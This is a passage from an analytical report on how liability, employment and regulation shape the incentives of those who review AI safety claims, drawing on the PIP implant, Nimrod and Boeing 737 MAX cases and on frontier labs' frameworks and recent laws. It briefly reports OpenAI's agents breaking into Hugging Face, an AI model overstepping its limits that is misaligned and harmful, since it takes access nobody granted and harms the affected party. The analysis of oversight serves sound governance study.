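French courts have ruled both ways on whether TÜV is liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. About 1,700 women then faced repaying their compensation until the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In February 2021, in a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The Paris court also found TÜV liable later that year, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

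In May 2023 the Cour de cassation let stand the finding of fault in the Aix case but cancelled the damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants made since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have been expected to notice the anomaly until November 2004. In another ruling, the Cour de cassation faulted an appeal court for starting TÜV's duty as late as September 2006, even though the purchasing records had contained earlier warning signs. It sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments the parties can appeal again. TÜV notes that other rulings that year permanently excluded some claimants. German courts have permanently dismissed the last claim for damages there, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*.

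An AI auditor could be in a similar position. If the developer of the invented model ran three trials but mentioned only one in its safety case, its computing bills might reveal the other two. Under the French approach, an auditor who had those bills and didn't ask about them could be at fault. But an auditor who never requested the bills would be harder to blame, so this liability can reward auditors for requesting fewer records. A law could prevent this by specifying the records that every auditor must examine.

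### Liability in the new AI laws

In June 2026 two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act". Under the draft, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would audit frontier models twice a year. IVOs are private bodies that the government licenses to check AI systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. In the earlier example, replacing liability for negligence with this rule lowers the evaluator's threshold from 88% to 50%.

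The same rule would probably have protected TÜV. The French courts held that TÜV had missed a warning sign but did not find that it knew about the fraud, and the criminal courts had treated it as one of PIP's victims. The immunity would also cover an evaluator who sincerely but carelessly reads an ambiguous trial in a friend's favour.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues list no immunity or special liability rule for these auditors in their comparison of the AI laws. If the Act has none, ordinary contract and negligence law would apply. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause that requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements" of the Act's section on developers' safety frameworks. An auditor can confirm compliance without endorsing any model as safe, so a person harmed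 by a model might find it hard to show that a bad audit caused the harm.

Connecticut's HB 5222, which became law in May 2026, changes the developer's legal position rather than the reviewer's. It set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Companies whose systems these IVOs verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The phrase suggests that a company could use the verification to help show that it took care, but that a court could still weigh it against other evidence.

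A benefit like this gives both careful and careless developers a reason to volunteer for review. In the earlier example of Tetenov's rule, applying cost 10 and acceptance was worth 1,000, so a test with a false-pass rate below 1% kept away developers that knew their systems were unsafe. If help in court is worth another 1,000, the limit falls to 0.5%, so reviewers have to be stricter to keep the same developers away. The benefit also makes a lenient IVO more attractive to developers that expect lawsuits. A state that offered the benefit and also made IVOs immune would leave injured people with a weaker case against the developer and almost none against the reviewer.

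### Protecting a finding of "unsafe"

An evaluator can also be sued for being too critical. Suppose its own losses match the public's, so it accepts only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. If every refusal brings a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs 60, refusing adds 6 to its expected loss, and its threshold falls to 30%. The fear of losing a client caused the same drop earlier. The evaluator could lose the 60 in legal fees and time even if it wins the case.

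Evaluators and developers could settle the evaluator's liability by contract, as part of the legal protections that Charnock and colleagues want them to agree on in advance. A developer could promise, for example, not to sue over any finding that the evaluator reached in good faith. A contract doesn't help researchers who test a public model without the developer's invitation, so protecting them would take a law or a public promise by the developer.

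Complete protection from liability would go too far, because a false finding of "unsafe" can delay a useful model and cost its developer a lot of money, and a rival's allies might publish one deliberately. Developers also need some remedy if an evaluator reveals their secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs that mishandle proprietary information should lose their designation and face other legal consequences. Protecting only honest findings and imposing a separate duty of confidentiality would address both problems, provided that developers can't claim information is secret just because it is embarrassing.

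Charnock and colleagues note that developers may also fear legal risk, because an embedded assessment could uncover improprieties. They suggest agreeing on procedures for cases where the law requires disclosure of the evaluator's findings. A developer that expects an evaluator's notes to be used in court has good reason to keep the evaluator from seeing its worst problems.

### Protecting a mistaken finding of "safe"

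The main argument for also protecting evaluators that wrongly accept a claim is that damages could far exceed the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a light AI audit costs at most about $600,000. If one audit in 1,000 led to a $1 billion judgment, the expected damages would be $1 million per audit, and a large firm would expect to lose money at that price. An evaluator with only $5 million in assets might still take the work, because it can't lose more than it has, and its expected loss is only $5,000 per audit. Full liability could therefore drive out the firms best able to compensate victims and leave the ones with the fewest assets.

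Supporters of immunity can also cite Dodd-Frank. If evaluators are liable for accepting false claims but protected when they refuse true ones, they may refuse too many or write reports too hedged to be useful. But rating agencies depend on many issuers, whereas some AI evaluators depend on a handful of developers for money and access. If that dependence has made an evaluator too lenient, a push towards caution would do less harm and might even bring it closer to the public's threshold.

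After the 1995 reform left auditors with less to fear from investors, they gave fewer warnings, even though they still had reputations to protect and a regulator to answer to. This suggests that giving AI evaluators immunity from lawsuits would be risky, since their mistakes may stay hidden for years and they would have even less to restrain them. PIP adds that immunity could leave victims without compensation, because the developer may be bankrupt by the time anyone discovers the harm.

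A government could choose an option between full liability and immunity, such as capping damages. In the earlier example, a cap that cuts the cost of a lawsuit from 50 to 10 lowers the threshold for an evaluator that is liable for negligence from 88% to 67%, compared with 50% under near-immunity. The government could also require every evaluator to carry insurance up to the cap, so that a firm with few assets couldn't ignore damages it would be unable to pay. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how an evaluator does its work, though they could struggle to set premiums with so few past cases.

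## Reviewers employed by the developer

People harmed by an AI model usually sue the company, so an employee who wrongly accepts a safety claim faces little personal legal risk. But the employee's salary, shares and promotion all come from the developer.

### What an insider can see and change

The internal reviewer of the invented claim asked for a larger trial two weeks before launch, but asking a few months earlier could have done much more. If the measured gap had stayed at five points, having about 400 novices in each group instead of 60 would have brought the whole interval below the threshold of ten. An internal reviewer who reads a trial's design can ask for larger groups before recruitment begins, whereas an outside evaluator who receives the finished safety case can only ask for a second trial, which would delay the launch.

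Insiders also learn things that nobody writes down, and they can follow a model through months of training, whereas METR had four weeks with GPT-5.

A drawback of early influence is that a reviewer who helped choose the stand-in task may be slow to admit later that it was the wrong one. The reviewer is then partly checking their own work, and the people who would have to redo the trial are colleagues they know personally.

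### Shares, and the habit of being overruled

Shares in the developer can make a reviewer lenient or strict. Suppose a reviewer owns shares worth $3 million. Any refusal delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 0.5%, which costs the reviewer $15,000. A disaster would halve the value of the shares, a loss of $1.5 million. If accepting a false claim has a 0.5% chance of causing such a disaster before the reviewer sells, it costs the reviewer $7,500 on average. A reviewer who considered only the shares would then accept every claim, including one known to be false. If the chance is 5%, accepting a false claim costs $75,000 on average, and the same reviewer would accept only claims at least 80% likely to be true. Even then, the shares reflect only the owners' losses from a disaster, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

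Leadership can also weaken a reviewer without applying pressure, by overruling most objections. Suppose a reviewer cares about the public's losses (9 from a false acceptance and 1 from a false rejection) but finds each objection a little unpleasant, equivalent to a loss of 0.5. If objections always succeed, the reviewer objects to any claim that is less than 85% likely to be true. If leadership overrules nine objections out of ten, each one does a tenth as much good on average but is just as unpleasant, so the reviewer objects only below 40%. An outsider looking at the records would see few objections and might conclude that the reviewer and leadership usually agreed.

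### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe inside the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

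The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that they needed further work. At a meeting in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job, and deliberately didn't mention how many hazards remained.

Two reviewers could have stopped this. The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly reading BAE's reports. The ministry's own Nimrod project team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet flying, then accepted the safety case. The team's leaders had delegated it to a fairly junior member without supervising him adequately.

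Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He also described years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, when managers paid more attention to financial targets than to airworthiness.

The project team counts as an internal reviewer here, even though it didn't develop the aircraft, because it approved the safety of something its own organisation needed to use. The case suggests that internal reviewers can accept a bad claim without anyone threatening them. An AI company could likewise assume that a new model is safe because its predecessors caused no disaster. It would have much less excuse, since those predecessors may have been in use for only a few months. But we can't tell from an inquiry into one accident how many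 other safety cases of the time had the same faults.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its certification work to a manufacturer's employees. They check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules, while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

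The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) describes heavy commercial pressure on the MAX programme. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, so it had reason to make its new system seem minor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

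Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while certification was under way. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often the pressure changed a decision, and some people may have counted an impatient email as undue pressure. Still, such a survey should understate the problem, because employees who are afraid to report pressure may not trust the survey either.

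Congress reformed the system in December 2020, after the two crashes. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and give that employee an adviser at the agency. The law also forbids supervisors to interfere with the work. Boeing also changed its management structure. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate against reviewers through their salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company lays off first.

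AI developers' internal reviewers have less protection than Boeing's did. Boeing's reviewers owed a duty to the FAA, which could discipline the company and ground its planes. Nobody at an American AI developer approves a model on a federal agency's behalf.

### Who decides that a model is below a threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and says what the company must do if a model acquires one. A decision that a model has not reached a threshold excuses the company from adding safeguards.

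OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or tests by outside experts. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI bases this decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

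Reviewers need some room for judgment, because a rule that relied on the score alone would accept a dangerous model whenever the test was weak. But the same freedom lets a lenient reviewer explain away a worrying score. The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible advice for designing safeguards, but it draws reviewers' attention to the disruption a refusal would cause while they are deciding.

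OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds a requirement that OpenAI explain in writing why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put more responsibility on named people. Under the 2025 version, staff wrote a capability report and collected internal criticism of it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The 2026 revisions gave those two bodies approval power over some risk reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers decisions to corporate governance bodies. The February 2025 version gives internal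 councils as examples.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff who run the tests | Staff who run the tests | Staff who run the tests |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics, then the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety councils |
| Decides | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies |
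| Board's part | A committee oversees major releases | Board and Trust learn of the decision first | No set role |

At all three companies, the people who write the assessment and the people who decide work for the same employer. The companies differ mainly in how visible a disagreement would be. If Anthropic's scaling officer refused to sign, the policy itself would show that something had gone wrong. If a member of OpenAI's advisory group disagreed, the group could still send leadership a favourable recommendation, and outsiders might never hear about the disagreement.

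### A cautious decision at OpenAI

Internal reviewers don't always favour a launch. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and advice from experts. OpenAI made the conservative decision to treat the model as dangerous before it had proof.

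The caution slowed OpenAI's development work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. The new monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold.

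The decision shows that an internal process can override a launch date, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so the company could easily imagine being blamed if a second model did something similar. Announcing that a model is extremely capable is also less embarrassing for an AI company than announcing that its safeguards don't work. We would learn more from a case in which internal reviewers stopped a launch over a weakness that made the product look bad, when there had been no recent incident.

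### When the evidence is a survey of staff

As models improve, they get the top score on many automated tests, and the tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, describes this problem for the company's threshold on automating AI research. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

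Sixteen is a small sample. Even if 17% of the staff who might have answered held the opposite view, a random group of sixteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic's staff know better than anyone what a junior researcher there does and where the model fails at that work. But their employer wants to release the model, and many of them presumably own shares in the company.

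These employees may instead overestimate the model. In a 2025 METR experiment, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI in the same way, their answers would make the company's claims more conservative. The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either in these surveys.

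The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that one of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model. This time it published the numbers without such a discussion.

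Talking to respondents can correct misunderstandings, but talking only to those who gave worrying answers biases the result. Suppose 20 employees are asked whether the model has crossed the threshold, and 4 think it has. If a quarter of those 4 and a quarter of the other 16 misread the question and give the opposite answer, 7 people answer "yes", 4 of them by mistake. Speaking only to those 7 corrects the 4 mistakes but misses the employee who mistakenly answered "no", so the final count is 3 instead of 4.

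That error is modest, and 3 is much closer to the truth than 7. The conversation itself may matter more, because an employee who has to defend a "yes" to the colleague preparing the release may decide that "probably not yet" is close enough. A company could avoid both problems by having someone outside the release team question every respondent and publishing the answers from before and after the questioning. Reporting the answers without follow-up, as Anthropic did in April, is cruder but lets readers judge the doubtful ones themselves.

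### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the accusation that the three researchers had passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The company replied the next day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), that it had acted "after a thorough investigation" and that the three had broken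 clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI has not published the details. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, however, says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He describes that communication as his job.

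In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer separate allegations about each of them. Korbak says he tried to follow the company's existing policies while it was still developing its rules for such an investigation. Balesni was coordinating with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. He says he consulted his managers, kept board members and executives informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

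The allegation against Wang concerns an executive's email account that OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a news article about Astra. They also mention a rumour about a shared board memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

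The main dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, and the researchers say the company punished conduct it had treated as normal a month before. Someone with access to the written policies and the messages could probably settle much of this, but outsiders have neither. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since employers often avoid publishing accusations against former staff. The researchers have an obvious interest in describing the dismissals as a safety issue.

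The effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe, so it could be large even if OpenAI was right. Suppose an internal reviewer has the same losses as the public, plus a loss of 100 units if dismissed. If the reviewer thinks each refusal carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the acceptance threshold is 80%. If news of the dismissals raises that estimate to 5%, the threshold falls to 40%. OpenAI could limit this effect by explaining exactly what its staff may not do, as the letter requests, because staff who know what is prohibited don't have to avoid everything that might be.

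There is no direct evidence yet that OpenAI's reviewers have become more lenient. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are afraid to speak, but they have a strong incentive to emphasise this. They also report that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, so many people there were willing to take a public position before October. A similar petition now would be a rough test of whether that has changed.

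The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It didn't, and METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with the company in November. But those agreements limit whom evaluators can talk to, and employees who remember what happened in October may be wary even of conversations that are allowed.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of the team that worked on controlling very advanced AI. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a memo he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing the confidential parts. Safety researchers may run this risk more often than other staff because their work involves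 asking outsiders for a second opinion.

### Separate reporting lines

One remedy is to have reviewers report to a manager who doesn't depend on the launch. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain created a Military Aviation Authority to regulate military aircraft separately from the teams that run them.

OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 has revived the argument over how separate reviewers should be. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

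TNW criticizes the change because no single team would now see all the risks together, but also argues in its favor that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, while an analyst who works beside the engineers can get a flaw fixed the same day. In terms of DeAngelo's formula, distance from the engineers makes a reviewer more willing to report a fault but less likely to discover one. Suppose an embedded reviewer discovers 80% of serious faults and reports half of those, for a quality of 0.4, and a separate reporting line would raise the share reported to 80%. Quality would then rise only if the reviewer still discovered more than half of the serious faults.

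A company can keep most of its reviewers' knowledge by leaving them in their current jobs and changing only who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. At Boeing, salaries and layoff rankings remained a weakness even after a reform meant to prevent retaliation, which suggests that the details of such a change matter. An AI developer could let its head of safety decide reviewers' pay and dismissals, and require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety.

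### Publishing disagreement

OpenAI records its advisory group's decisions and reasons and lets employees request a summary, except for highly sensitive information. Outsiders can read the reasoning behind a launch but have no regular way to learn whether anyone opposed it. A developer could publish how many reviewers disagreed, on what grounds, and whether leadership overruled them. For the reviewer in the earlier example, whose objections almost always fail, publication would give each objection some effect even when leadership rejects it.

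When Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it also published a critique by an internal team, next to METR's external review. Internal critics will probably write more carefully if they know the public will read their work, which may improve their arguments but could also make the critics less frank. With only three or four reviewers, colleagues can also guess who objected. Reviewers might be franker if they sent private notes to the board and the developer published a count of their objections.

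### Protected disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI already had a policy allowing any employee to raise concerns about its safety framework.

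These protections suit an employee who knows of a specific and substantial danger. They do much less for a reviewer who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and that the company should require 90%. They also don't clearly cover conversations with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of the company. A researcher who tells an outside evaluator too much could therefore have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general, even though the evaluator is more likely to understand the problem.

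A law that protected every conversation with an evaluator would make trade secrets hard to keep. A narrower rule could protect employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions in good faith, while still letting the developer restrict what the evaluator publishes. Such a rule would cover a case like Korbak's, as he tells it.

### Independent board committees

A board committee can overrule executives, which no advisory group can do. OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee was hardly independent, since its four leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September 2024, when OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee with authority to delay a release. The company also promised that the committee would approve a safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches. Criteria approved months ahead are harder to relax in the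 week before a launch.

California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure under agreements that, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), require its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. That mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, so a director who votes to delay a launch doesn't have to justify the cost to shareholders. This removes a reason for directors to be lenient but gives them no new information.

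Directors are much further from the work than any internal reviewer, and much of what they know comes from executives who want to launch. If the executives' summary of the invented trial mentioned a five-point gap but omitted the interval, even an independent committee would probably accept the claim. The committee could meet the internal reviewers without executives present, read their original recommendation and employ a few technical staff of its own. It could also insist on hearing from a safety employee before the company dismisses them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's committee a week after losing their jobs, when they could no longer look anything up for it.

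## Regulators and the auditors they license

Government regulators can often legally require a developer to provide information, while company directors may have to rely on executives for it. A developer also can't dismiss officials who reject its safety claims. Critics of drug regulation have argued for decades that officials in this position are too cautious.

### Why officials might refuse too much

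The argument is that officials will set a higher acceptance threshold than the public would want if four premises are all true. First, when a regulator approves a harmful product, people can see the harm and trace it to the approval. Second, when it delays a good product, most of the people who would have benefited never find out. Third, officials' careers and budgets suffer mainly from mistakes the public can see. Fourth, officials lose little by keeping a product off the market.

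Suppose again that the public loses 9 from a false acceptance and 1 from a false rejection, so its threshold is 90%. An official shares these losses only when blamed for the mistake. If the official expects blame for half of all false acceptances but only one in twenty false rejections, the official's expected losses are 4.5 and 0.05, and the official's threshold rises to about 99%.

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but had never, as far as he could find, investigated a failure to approve a drug. This supports the second and third premises, at least for that period. But people can notice delay too. In October 1988, AIDS activists who knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access.

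The premises fit AI less well. False acceptances come to light slowly unless they cause a disaster, while a delayed developer can complain to politicians at once. If officials expected blame for one in twenty false acceptances and half of all false rejections, their threshold would be 47%. The fourth premise fails almost everywhere, because almost no government body can block an AI model's release until it is satisfied.

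Even the power to stop models might not make officials cautious. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model would stay in use until the Secretary acted. An unnecessary suspension would publicly cost a company a lot of money, while a decision to do nothing would attract attention only if a disaster followed. Fear of blame, which makes drug regulators slow to approve drugs, could therefore make the Secretary slow to suspend a model.

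### Drug standards that are too strict and too lax

If blame made the FDA too cautious in general, its standards would be too strict for most diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least expected harm for different diseases. Under the usual standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A looser standard approves more drugs that don't work but rejects fewer that do. Isakov and colleagues used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the relative harm of these two mistakes.

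The answer depends on the disease, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the working drugs at the 2.5% standard. If the standard were loosened to 27.9%, the same trials would detect about 99% of them.

| Standard | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs missed | Loss if a missed drug costs 10 and a useless one costs 1 | Loss if a missed drug costs 1 and a useless one costs 5 |
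|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 200 | 2,025 | 325 |
| 27.9% | 279 | 13 | 409 | 1,408 |

The first set of costs might fit a fatal disease that has no treatment, and the second a milder disease whose drugs have serious side effects.

The looser standard in the table is a real estimate. In the working-paper version of the study, the best standard for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than eleven times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was stricter than 2.5%. The same method gives 3.2% for a hypothetical trial of a heart-failure device, close to normal practice.

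These results fit a rule that is too rigid, not a regulator that is too cautious about everything, because one standard for every disease is bound to be too strict for some and too lax for others. Fear of blame may still help explain the rigidity, since an official can defend applying the usual standard more easily than making an exception. The results depend on cost estimates that reasonable people could dispute. They also concern a statistical convention, and the FDA's actual decisions may be more flexible.

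The FRONTIER Act would judge a developer's precautions case by case, counting them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A reviewer would therefore have to consider what the public loses when a model is delayed. But nobody can measure a new model's benefits precisely, so a lenient reviewer could justify accepting almost any precautions by assuming enormous benefits.

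### Pressures towards leniency

Regulators also have reasons to accept too much. The fees that drug companies pay the FDA threaten its independence less than clients' fees threaten an auditor's, because a company that the FDA refuses can't go to another regulator. But Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first, which gives drug companies as a group some influence over the agency's budget.

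Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will charge each large AI developer a proportionate share of the law's cost, so the agency that administers the law loses no money by being strict with one of them.

Officials may also hope for a job in the industry. This could make them lenient, because they don't want to annoy a future employer, or strict, because a company may pay well for someone who knows how to satisfy a demanding regulator. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, so a government that wants experts will mostly hire from those companies and lose people to them.

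The shortage of experts also makes regulators depend on companies for advice. California's SB 813, a law on private AI reviewers, requires the state to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may object to a proposal that favours one of them, but they would all benefit from an easy standard.

Competition between jurisdictions can weaken rules before any regulator applies them. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement for frontier developers. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state quietly dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois also faced fierce lobbying, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI, but kept its requirement. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

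An AI developer gains little by moving its offices out of Illinois, because the state's registration rule also covers models deployed there. To avoid the rule, the company would have to stop serving customers in the state. Looking for a weaker law to follow instead is easier, but Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law in place of its own only if that law is at least substantially equivalent, including its audits. A state agency must decide what counts as equivalent, so a developer that wants weaker rules has good reason to lobby that agency.

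The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. That would largely end competition between states to attract developers with weaker rules, but it would also stop a state from imposing stricter rules if federal officials were too lenient.

Politicians also want AI companies to move quickly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry objected to the audit requirements in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, released in June. Voters seem to have different priorities. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But each voter has little at stake in any one decision, while a developer may have billions,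 so officials will probably hear much more from developers.

### Government testers who need an invitation

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments, but developers decide whether to give them access. Both run on public money rather than developers' fees, but a developer can still withdraw access after an unfavourable report. That would seriously hinder an institute whose job includes testing models before release.

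CAISI also depends on politicians. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, and no law requires it to exist, so a later Secretary could presumably close it. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A harsh review could therefore upset both the developer that supplied the model and an administration that wants developers to keep volunteering.

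Voluntary access also affects which models the institutes see. Suppose developers offer an institute ten models in a year and withhold six others. The institute finds a serious fault in one of the ten, while three of the six withheld models have serious faults. The institute would report a fault rate of 10%, but the rate for all sixteen models is 25%. Each institute could help readers allow for this by listing the models it asked for and didn't get. Developers might then refuse less often, although one that felt shamed by the list might stop cooperating.

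A developer can also present a government test as government approval. The institute has no power to refuse a model, so it can deny having accepted one, but customers may not notice the difference between testing and approval. California addressed a similar risk in SB 813, which requires the state to publish a prominent statement that its criteria for private reviewers are not an endorsement of any AI system.

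### What the European Union can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents and test a model without the company's consent, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

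With these powers, the Office doesn't have to fear losing access. But developers can release a model without its approval, so it isn't a licensing authority like the FDA. The Office also relies on developers to explain much of what it finds, and it is part of the Commission, which wants more AI investment in Europe.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 working days.

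The exception for a failed search gives developers an incentive to offer evaluators poor terms. A developer chooses its own evaluators and negotiates their terms, so it could offer little time, little money and no right to publish, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. It would have to take the missing evaluation into account when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable, but it would make that decision itself. The AI Office could discourage such offers by asking to see the terms.

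### Private reviewers under American law

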